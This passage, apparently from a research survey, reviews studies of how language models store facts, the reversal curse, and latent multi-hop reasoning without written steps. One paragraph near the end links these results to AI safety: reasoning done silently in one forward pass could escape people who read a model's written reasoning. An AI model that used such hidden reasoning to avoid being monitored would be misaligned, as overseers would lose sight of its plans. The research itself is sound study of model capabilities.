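If a remembered fact were one entry in the model, a model that has the fact and can do a task should get that fact right on that task. Elhelo and colleagues could test this on 1,031 pairs of a fact and a task. In 47.9% of them, the model did not get the fact right on the task by the expected checkpoint. For the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, the figure was 50.3%, though it fell to 33.5% under a stricter standard for what counts as reliable.

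A single record could produce some of these failures if models hold some facts more firmly than others. A weak record might let a model pick Paris out of four options but not produce the name. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts that the model could already produce appeared on other tasks on time in 40% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 42% for facts that it had only chosen from options or judged true. (Both ranges leave out the true-or-false task as a target, since it came late in training and had higher rates throughout.) The lowest rate overall was for continuing a plain sentence, and a model can continue "The capital city of France is" in many ways without mentioning Paris.

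Elhelo and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. If the log-probability of the right answer depended only on how well the fact was learned and how hard the task was, it would be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task. In the final model, 23% of the variance came from particular combinations of fact and task. This is some evidence against the explanation, but a probability can't exceed 1, so well-known facts have little room to differ between tasks, and this limit alone could produce some of that 23%.

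They got more direct evidence by removing parts of the network. In four models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, they searched for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons (a neuron here is one key with its value) that supported one fact on one task. For the capital of France asked as an open question, the set had to meet three criteria:

- Necessity: when the researchers set the output of these components to zero, the model should no longer answer "Paris".
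- Sufficiency: when they replaced "France" in the question with meaningless characters, and patched in these components' activity from a run on the original question, the model should answer "Paris" again.
- Specificity: neither change should affect the capital of France on other tasks, or other capitals on the same task.

They found such sets in all four models and checked them on wordings that the search had not used. In the main example, the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set cut accuracy on its own fact-task pair by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Patching recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless characters. The search did not allow any component to serve the same fact in two tasks, but even without this rule, the sets for two tasks shared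 only about 5% of their neurons on average.

Elhelo and colleagues argue against the idea that a model keeps a single record of each fact and reads it in different ways for different tasks. If it did, removing the record should damage the fact on every task, and removing the mechanism that reads it for one task should damage every fact on that task. Removing the sets they found had neither effect. Each set was specific to both a fact and a task, and they argue that a reading mechanism that specific would already encode the fact.

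This shows that some of what a model needs to recall a fact is specific to the task, but it doesn't rule out a shared record. The search penalised any set that affected other tasks, so it would have avoided a shared record if one existed. The sufficiency test doesn't rule one out either, because the patched activity came from a complete run on the original question, and earlier parts of the network could have supplied the information it carried. The researchers say that a sufficient set need not fully encode the fact.

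They also distinguish their finding from redundancy. If a model had several interchangeable copies of a fact, removing one should do little harm, because another could take its place. Here the removal damaged one task, and the components for other tasks did not make up for it. The researchers did not count how many sets of components support the same fact on the same task, so there may be redundancy too.

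In the theory of belief bases, an agent who removes, or "contracts", the belief that Paris is the capital of France no longer holds it for any purpose. After one of these removals, a model may fail the open question but still choose Paris from a list, so it hasn't given up the belief in that sense. Some of the tasks used the fact as one step of a two-hop question, and the components that handled this were also largely separate from those that answered the direct question. A model may keep copies of a fact at different depths, a possibility that a later section discusses.

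### One fact, two directions

The word order in which a model learns a fact also matters. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. They then tested whether the model could give the description from the name and the name from the description.

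| Order in training | Same order in the question | Opposite order in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given only the description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Training it on other facts in both orders, so that it could learn the pattern, did not help. The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 named a parent of 79% of celebrities, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son.

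GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", so the model does not lack the logic. The failure probably comes from the way models learn to predict text. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, whereas the reverse question requires predicting A after B. A larger training set does not remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely, so a rare fact may appear in only one order.

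A belief set that contains "A is B" also contains "B is A", because each follows from the other. A belief base might list only one, but it still treats them as equivalent in what they imply. A language model can store "A is B" and still be unable to derive "B is A" without first writing something down.

Several methods now reduce the problem. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added training sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and never showed the model the reversed facts. A one-billion-parameter model then answered 50% of reverse questions correctly, up from almost none.

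They also proved this can work in a much simplified one-layer transformer. After training on forward facts alone, the weights that would lead from B back to A do not favour the right answer. The extra sentences strengthen the links from each name to itself. Gradient descent tends towards solutions that are simple in a particular mathematical sense, and the simplest way to fit both kinds of sentence also strengthens the links from B back to A. The proof assumes the model represents the reverse relation as the exact opposite of the forward one.

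In that case, the model works out the reverse fact during training and then has it in its weights. The reverse fact counts as stored because the model doesn't need the forward fact as a premise when it answers. No text in the training data states the reverse fact, so a search of that data would wrongly suggest that the model must derive it when asked.

A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store it as two entries. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods in which the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. With one of these methods, Gemma-3 4B correctly answered 45% of reverse questions about invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to zero. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were also far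 apart. Given the change in hidden state between two facts, a linear classifier could not predict whether the second was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. This suggests that the model stored each direction separately, though a more complicated link that the classifier can't detect might still connect them.

### Facts that a model can't always reach

By early 2026, the difference between directions was much smaller in leading models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank to 2 points. But the training data may well contain these facts in both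 orders, so this doesn't show that the models can now reverse a fact they learned in only one order.

When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. Another explanation is that once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can go from the band to the club, which is the direction it learned. An entry with only one direction could then be enough to answer the question.

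They mainly wanted to distinguish facts that a model has not stored from those it has stored but can't recall. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it, without any reasoning, after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model answered four different questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. The models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least popular pages, but directly recalled only 63% of those.

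Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs one success to count as encoded and four to count as known. But when models designed for reasoning could reason first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Strict scoring doesn't easily explain this result.

Surprisingly, reasoning helps with questions like these, even though they have nothing to break into steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why this happens in Gemini-2.5-Flash. They first replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length as the original reasoning. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model was evidently using the extra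 computation. Beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler, accuracy fell again.

The content of the reasoning also helped. The model gave a wrong name when it had to identify the tenth king of Nepal immediately. When it could reason first, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the remaining facts from that list, with reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

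*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that further training improves their reasoning. It also notes that the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings up the memory, which doesn't have to be a deduction.

Facts like these belong to the belief base if the model can state them without using other facts as premises, and "Let me think." contains no premises. The model may silently combine other facts while it processes the filler, but it is hard to see what those facts would be for a question such as the year in which someone entered a hall of fame. Since the names of nine kings do not imply the name of the tenth, they seem to work as cues, much as reciting the start of a poem helps someone remember the next line.

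So these facts mostly do belong to the base B. But a language model limited to one forward pass may not be able to reach everything in its base, as an ideal reasoner always can. D_c(B), the propositions that a model reaches from B with an amount of computation c, can therefore leave out some of B itself.

The test of dependence could show whether a written fact is a premise or only a cue for recall. If it is a premise, changing it should change the answer to match, as with Bono and Ali Hewson. If it is only a cue, a false version should make recall less reliable without leading to any particular new answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that answers were correct less often when the reasoning included at least one false fact, even among answers to the same question. This fits both possibilities, since they did not check whether the wrong answers followed from the false facts.

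Written reasoning may also help by drawing on components that serve other tasks. Elhelo and colleagues removed the components that Gemma-2-9B uses to name the country a landmark is in. Accuracy fell by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in writing first. They then removed the components for a different task instead, choosing the one where removal did the most damage. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% with written reasoning. The model seems to have several ways to reach the same fact, and written reasoning lets it use more of them.

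### Fragmented belief

A philosophical theory of human belief allows for something similar. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes Robert Stalnaker's argument that people fail to believe everything that follows from their beliefs partly because those beliefs are divided among separate belief states, or fragments. Someone may have one premise in one fragment and a second in another, and never put them together.

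Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, developed this idea by asking under what conditions a person can get at a piece of information. Someone may have a word in her vocabulary and use it without difficulty, yet be unable to think of it when a puzzle calls for it. Elga and Rayo therefore represent a mind by an access table, which assigns a batch of information to each purpose. For a model that learned about Oasis in one direction, part of the table might look like this:

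| What the model has to do | Information available |
|---|---|
| Say where Oasis played its first gig | The Boardwalk |
| Say at once which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk | None |
| Choose that band from four options | Oasis |
| Name that band after written reasoning | Oasis |

The table describes the evidence better than a single list does, because the results on tasks, directions and reasoning all show that a model can have a fact available for one purpose and not for another. With the table, we don't have to choose one row as what the model really believes.

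Stalnaker's older version of the theory fits the reversal curse less well, because each fragment contains everything that follows from its contents. "A is B" and "B is A" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so any fragment that contains one must contain the other. Fragments can accommodate the curse only if answers to different questions about the same fact can come from different fragments. Elga and Rayo's table allows this, but it would allow almost any other pattern too, so it records where a model fails without predicting it.

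A thinker can also fail to use what she knows for reasons other than fragmentation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2004) gives the example of a bad chess player who considers both the rules and the position of the pieces, and still chooses the worse move. She has all the information in the same fragment but fails to work out what follows from it. Schwarz has more recently called fragmentation models promising but "a crude simplification".

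Both kinds of failure seem to occur in language models. The Nepal example looks like a problem of access, because the right cues made the name available. The filler result looks more like a limit on processing, because the repeated sentence gave the model more computation but no new cue. An access table can include the amount of computation as a condition, but then it describes more than how information is divided up.

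A belief base for a language model would therefore need to record the conditions under which each fact is available. This makes contraction harder than deleting an item from a list. To remove the fact about Oasis, a developer would have to make it unavailable under every condition in the table, including those nobody thought to test.

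## Can models combine facts they already know without writing out the steps?

A model that can recall each of two facts may still fail to combine them. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, gave this failure a name and a measure. Take all the two-hop questions for which a model gets both single hops right. It can say who performed *Imagine*, for instance, and also whom John Lennon married. The compositionality gap is the share of these questions that it still gets wrong when it has to go from the song to the spouse:

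compositionality gap = (both single hops right, two-hop question wrong) / (both single hops right)

An ideal reasoner would have a gap of zero. For a language model that has to answer without writing out the steps, the gap is a rough estimate of how much of Cn(B), everything that follows from its stored facts, is missing from D_c(B), the part it can reach in one forward pass.

In a paper that first appeared in 2022, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family and found that larger models knew more facts but were not better at combining them. As size increased, the models improved faster on questions that needed one fact than on questions that combined two, so the gap between them did not shrink.

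Later models narrowed the gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks. Two required recalling facts, namely the capital of the country a park is in and the birth year of a book's author. One of the others was arithmetic, and the last was translating a word's antonym into Spanish. In Meta's Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that could reason before answering.

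The gap is still easy to see in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports results for three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains.

In that paper, from November 2026, the models answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions. They often gave the bridge entity instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

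Another of the 20 chains leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. A model could easily get this right without identifying France, because the tower is in Paris and the two names very often appear together. Any such answer still counts as a successful combination of two facts when the gap is calculated.

### Shortcuts

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut that could let a model answer correctly without combining facts. One links the first entity in the question to the answer, and the other links the question's wording to a common answer. The paper's example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended route is to recall her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But a model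 could skip the year because Johansson is American, so her name often appears near "United States", or because "United States" is a likely way to complete almost any sentence that ends with "in the country of".

Press and colleagues had tried to avoid this by choosing facts that were unlikely to occur together, but they did not check the choice against actual text. Yang and colleagues checked it using Dolma, a public collection of training text. The person and the answer appeared together at least once for 85% of the questions, and for 100% of those about the capital of a person's country. A correct answer to one of these questions is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, though the models did not necessarily use a shortcut for all of them, since a model may well not store a connection between two names that appeared together once.

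Yang and colleagues then built a dataset called SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". They started from pairs of facts in Wikidata and left out relations that tend to link the first and last entities directly, such as a novel's main character and that character's creator. They also left out cases where the first entity gives away the bridge, as "University of Washington" gives away the United States. This produced about 100,000 test questions. They then searched 4.8 billion public documents and deleted every question whose first and last entities appeared in the same document, which left 7,232 questions.

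The search was an approximation, because most developers don't publish their training data. The researchers also checked for the same pairs of entities across the web using Google Search, and the models still did well on certain types of question.

Even with direct links between entities removed, a model can still guess an answer from the question's wording. So for each model, Yang and colleagues also asked the question with the first entity missing, as in "the year the person was born". If the model answered both versions correctly, they discarded the question. They also discarded answers in which the model listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge first. Then, for the questions where a model knew both single facts, they calculated the share of two-hop answers that were right. This share, which they call latent composability, is 1 minus the compositionality gap, with the discarded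 cases left out.

They tested 41 models. These were the results for two of the best at the time:

| Bridge entity | Example of a question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | What is the national anthem of the country where this university is? | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in this person's birth year? | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | | 8.4% | 7.6% |

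The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country, because the search for shared documents removed most of the other country questions. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of how well a model combines facts in general, and the high figure for countries comes from few questions.

When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, and the type of bridge made much less difference. It knew the facts and could combine them, but when the bridge was a year, it could rarely do so in a single forward pass.

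Yang and colleagues suggest that countries are easier because models more often see facts about a country together, or already combined, during pretraining. A university's country may also be one of the first things a model recalls about it. If early layers add the country to the university's hidden state, the model completes the first hop early. A person's birth year may be less prominent.

To find out how much these precautions mattered, the researchers made a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filters. Models scored about three times as high on it, so testing them only on this dataset would have made them seem much better at latent reasoning than they were.

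The clearest case of a model combining facts without a shortcut comes from OLMo 7B, a smaller model. Its developers published its training data in order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the first and last entities in each question had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 two-hop questions for which the model knew both single facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. The model answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The success rate is low, but the results are good evidence that even a small model occasionally derives an answer from natural facts in one forward pass.

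### Two and three hops in newer models

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to join unrelated facts. A dataset from January 2026 uses a number to link them. One of its questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. It is hard to think of a text that would connect rubidium with that writer.

The first hop in these questions always gives an integer, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The second hop uses that integer to identify an element, an award winner or a state (by the order in which it joined the union). A third hop might ask for the state's motto or the winner's year of birth. Each template has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. The dataset also excludes descriptions that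 work almost like names. For example, a model may link "the 17th US president" to Andrew Johnson so directly that asking for his birthday is closer to one hop than two.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first, so the questions are answerable. Without written reasoning, the results were much lower:

| Model and condition | Two hops | Three hops |
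|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Unlike the SOCRATES scores, these accuracies include questions for which a model may not have known one of the facts. This probably affects GPT-4's scores most.

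The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It contained no information about the answer, and repeating the question several times worked about as well. The model reads the question and the filler in the same forward pass, so the filler adds hidden states but no layers. As we saw earlier, filler can also help a model recall a single fact, so some of the improvement here may come from better recall of the separate facts.

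Newer models did not always do better, as Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5. Results also depended on which facts were tested. On two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 with filler rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

The Gemini results are somewhat uncertain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. The test worked around this by supplying the start of the model's reply and counting any response that included reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could have gone unreported, but replies were limited to 20 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro still did badly on four-hop questions, which should have been easy with written reasoning.

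In January 2023, a public forecasting site asked whether language models would be able to answer two questions by 2026 without a chain of thought. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the right sum in all 128 attempts. The harder one requires using a sum to look up another fact. It asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, and Opus 4.5 never did.

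Larger sets of similar questions showed the same pattern. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on sums of two facts but 7.3% when it had to turn the sum into the name of an element. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 89.0% and 36.0%. A model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element. So recalling two facts in one forward pass seems to be much easier than using the result of one step to recall something else.

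### GPT-6 Astra

A September 2026 test found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle longer chains. The test used 24 handmade prompts and collected 540 answers from Astra and 540 from OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts told the models to give the final answer as their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. Since the questions were new, the models could not have memorised them from their training data.

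Four of the prompts form a series in which each one after the first adds a step to the start of the previous one and leaves the rest the same. For the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The second prompt refers to Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube. The third refers to the Danube only as the longest river that flows through Ulm, and the fourth refers to Ulm only as the birth city of Albert Einstein.

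| Starting point | Steps to the element | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra mostly succeeded with four or five steps, while Sol had trouble even with three. These step counts are rough, because counting letters is not a hop from one entity to another in the usual sense.

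Accuracy fell most with the last addition, which required Astra to supply Einstein's birthplace. It dropped from 62% (31 of 50) to 20% (4 of 20), too large a difference to put down to chance. Astra very likely knows such a well-known fact, so the drop looks more like a limit on how many steps it can do without writing them out than a gap in its knowledge.

Astra could have skipped some of the steps. Few airports are named after inventors, so the end of the question might be enough to identify this one without the river or the city. All four prompts also have the same answer, and since most surnames have four to ten letters, there are only a few plausible elements to guess from. But if Astra had relied only on the end of the question, it should have done about equally well on all four prompts. Its accuracy fell, which suggests that it used the early steps for at least some of its answers.

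Astra also answered a very different kind of question correctly in all 20 attempts, while Sol did so in one. The question starts from a country whose flag is a red disc on a white field, goes to the grain used to brew its national drink, and asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as that grain. Neither model could decode a short cipher from a single example, which takes many more steps.

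These percentages come from too few prompts to compare with scores on a large dataset. But they show that a model available in 2026 can sometimes solve chains on which every model in the January test was close to guessing. Astra reportedly passes its hidden states through some of its layers more than once, and a later section discusses why that might help.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

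Open-weight models had more trouble with long chains, at least on a different set of questions. In October 2026, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues) tested 15 of them with reasoning switched off. It used chains of up to six hops, built from Wikidata relations such as director, founder and birth year, and counted a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about every fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, but at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

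The researchers also gave the models the facts in the prompt. They replaced every entity with an invented name and added 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so that the models could not rely on memory. The models answered every two-hop question correctly, and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Kimi, the best model on longer chains, answered 81% of four-hop questions correctly, but only 29% of six-hop questions.

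So these models can follow a chain of facts in one forward pass, at least for a few hops, if the facts are in the prompt. They do much worse when they must also recall the facts. The true difference may be even larger than the measured one. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that should have been further apart, but unlike Yang and colleagues, they did not search training text for entities that appear together. Shortcuts may therefore have raised the scores for remembered facts, though they can't have raised those for invented names.

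Some problems remain hard even when the facts are in the prompt. In another test, Detkov and colleagues gave models a random network as a list of connections. The same three groups of models named a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding the more distant point is harder than following a single chain because each point may have several neighbours, and the model has to rule out any that are also directly connected to the start.

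### Right answers without a bridge

Language models can combine some facts without writing out the steps. In 2024, the best models already did so for most of the questions about countries in SOCRATES. Whether a model succeeds depends on the model, the kind of fact, the number of hops, the amount of computation allowed and how the model learned the facts. Models have had much less success in combining facts that researchers taught them separately after pretraining.

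The broader claim mattered to people who work on AI safety because of an argument that *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes. If models struggle to combine even two facts without writing anything down, then the complicated reasoning needed to cause serious harm may also have to appear in text, where people could read it. The results for Astra weaken that argument, although six steps about airports and elements are still much simpler than the reasoning behind a complicated plan.

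When testing which facts a model stores, a wrong answer is easier to interpret than a right one, because the model may have derived the right answer or reached it by a shortcut.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 shows signs of an intermediate answer on some two-step questions but not on others. They used the logit lens to read the model's hidden states, looking only at questions for which it answered each step and the combined question correctly. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym clearly appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, they detected no sign of the director before the year. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.22).

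Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second method of reading hidden states, and an experiment that intervened on those states also supported the distinction. This makes it less likely that the logit lens just missed the director. Most individual answers also showed either a strong trace of the intermediate answer or almost none.

Researchers can choose questions that make direct links a less likely explanation for correct answers, without looking inside the model. The questions that pass through a number do this fairly well, because the same template has many starting points and many answers. To keep getting them right through direct links alone, a model would need to have memorised a separate link for each question, between things that rarely appear together. The four prompts about Belgrade and the Danube are weaker evidence in this respect, since they all lead to one element.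 Starting the same chain from people born in other cities would test whether Astra's answers change to match.

One of the films in Khandelwal and Pavlick's data is *Cape Fear*, whose director, Martin Scorsese, was born in 1942. If the model goes straight from the film to the year, without first identifying the director, then it has stored 1942 as a fact about *Cape Fear*, even though anyone asking for the director's birth year would assume the model derived it. In that case, teaching the model that someone else directed the film should not change the year it gives.

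## Can models combine new facts that they learned separately?

Shortcuts are hard to rule out with natural facts because nobody can check every sentence that a model learned from. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts. No text from before the experiment mentions an invented person, so the model can't already link her to the answer. If the researchers also put the two facts about her in separate documents, the new text doesn't link her to the answer either. The model can then answer correctly only by combining the facts or by guessing, and it is easy to estimate how often guesses would be right.

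### Two invented facts

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans ran four experiments with invented facts for *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025). In the first, they fine-tuned four finished models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o), which means they trained them further on a small set of new text.

The new text described 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The names are odd because the researchers wanted each to be a single token for Llama. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born, and Hay is the bridge entity.

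A model could fail at this just because it had never practised two-hop questions. So for 450 of the triplets, the training text also included the two-hop question and its answer, once with written reasoning and once without. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for the test. Each question and answer was written in 30 ways, which made 68,580 pairs in total.

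All four models learned the single facts almost perfectly. They combined the facts well when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Accuracy might hide partial success, so for Llama and Qwen the researchers also measured the probability that the models assigned to the right city. The right city was about as probable as an answer taken at random from another question, and this barely changed during training.

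Both facts are in such a model's base, since it can state each of them without the other. Together they imply that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, so that conclusion is in Cn(B). It is also in D_c(B) if the budget c is a written chain of thought, but not if it is a single forward pass. Adding a sentence to a belief base immediately adds all its consequences to the belief set, but these models had to write out their reasoning to reach this conclusion.

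### Attempts to connect the facts

A forward pass can't return to an earlier layer. If a model doesn't identify Hay as Russ's spouse until layer 20 but can look up Hay's birthplace only in layer 10, by then it is too late. This can't be the whole explanation, because if facts were stored in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time, and the models should have scored around 50%.

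The researchers tested it anyway, in Llama 3 8B. They taught the model the marriages while changing only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24, and finally the two-hop questions with all layers free to change. They ran this sequence twice. The probability of the right answers rose slightly but stayed close to chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training in stages also made the model worse at single facts and at written reasoning, and the final stage could have undone some of the separation between the two sets of facts.

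They also tried to get the model to identify the bridge by adding a reward to the usual training objective when it represented Hay in layer 10 of 32 at the words for Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this for the questions it was trained on, but not for new ones, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve. We can't conclude that identifying the bridge doesn't help, because the model still wasn't doing it on the test questions. The reward also didn't cover the second step, using Hay to look up a city.

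### Facts that appear together

The third experiment put the two facts in the same document or prompt. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on documents that gave a marriage and then the spouse's birthplace, always in that order because of the reversal curse. In the other, they did no fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, along with those of ten other couples in random order. In both versions, the model answered some two-hop questions correctly without writing out any reasoning first.

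Adding Russ and Hay's heights to the document, and that they liked to go climbing together, made little difference. Putting facts about three other couples between the two sentences lowered accuracy, and putting facts about ten there reduced it to chance, although the right answers remained more probable than random ones.

When both facts are in one document, the model sees "Showing" soon after "Russ", and the researchers suggest that it may learn to predict one directly from the other. If so, it has memorised a shortcut, and Showing is stored as an answer about Russ. They could have tested this by editing Hay's birthplace afterwards and asking about Russ's spouse again, but they did not. When the facts are in the prompt, the model has no chance to memorise a shortcut, so it must be combining them. However, this doesn't show that it can combine facts from its base, because it doesn't have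 to recall them.

### One new fact and one old one

The clearest success came from the fourth experiment, which combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. Llama had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers then asked it who created Nadia's favourite language.

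They made 17 small datasets like this, each with around 20 invented facts, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The training text contained no two-hop questions. Across 63 question types, the models recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning.

That 20% is better than it sounds, because a model can't combine a fact it doesn't know. If the models had combined every pair of facts they knew, and knowing one fact was independent of knowing the other, they would have scored about

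0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

and so they achieved

0.20 / 0.64 ≈ 0.31

or a little under a third of what was possible. This is only an estimate, since both percentages are averages over very different types of question. Accuracy varied a lot between types, and some of the right answers must have been guesses, especially where there were few plausible options.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans say that shortcuts can't explain this result. That seems right for programming languages, since it is hard to see how a surname could suggest Scala, but it is less certain for some of the other facts. One dataset gave people's countries of birth, and Nadia's was Finland, where Virtanen is a common surname. A model might link the surname to facts about Finland without using what it had just learned.

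So a model can add a new fact to its base and, at least sometimes, derive consequences from it in a single forward pass. The researchers suspect that this works for Nadia and not for Russ because of the bridge entity. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. The hidden state that leads to the output may not work as an input to the next step. Writing the name down solves this, because the name then becomes an input like any other word. Scala has presumably appeared in both roles many times in pretraining, which might be why it works better as a bridge, but the researchers did not test this and say they can't yet explain the difference.

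### Is fine-tuning to blame?

Fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining. A real fact appears in many contexts over a long period of pretraining, whereas each of these invented facts appeared in a few dozen stock wordings. If that difference caused the failure with Russ and Hay, we can infer little from it about most of what a model has learned.

Three findings partly answer this objection, though they don't show that the models stored invented facts in the same way as natural ones. The models used the invented facts successfully in written reasoning, so they had learned more than the sentences themselves. The reversal curse affects facts from both pretraining and fine-tuning, which suggests that the two have something in common. In preliminary tests, differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing did not explain why the fourth experiment succeeded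 where the first failed.

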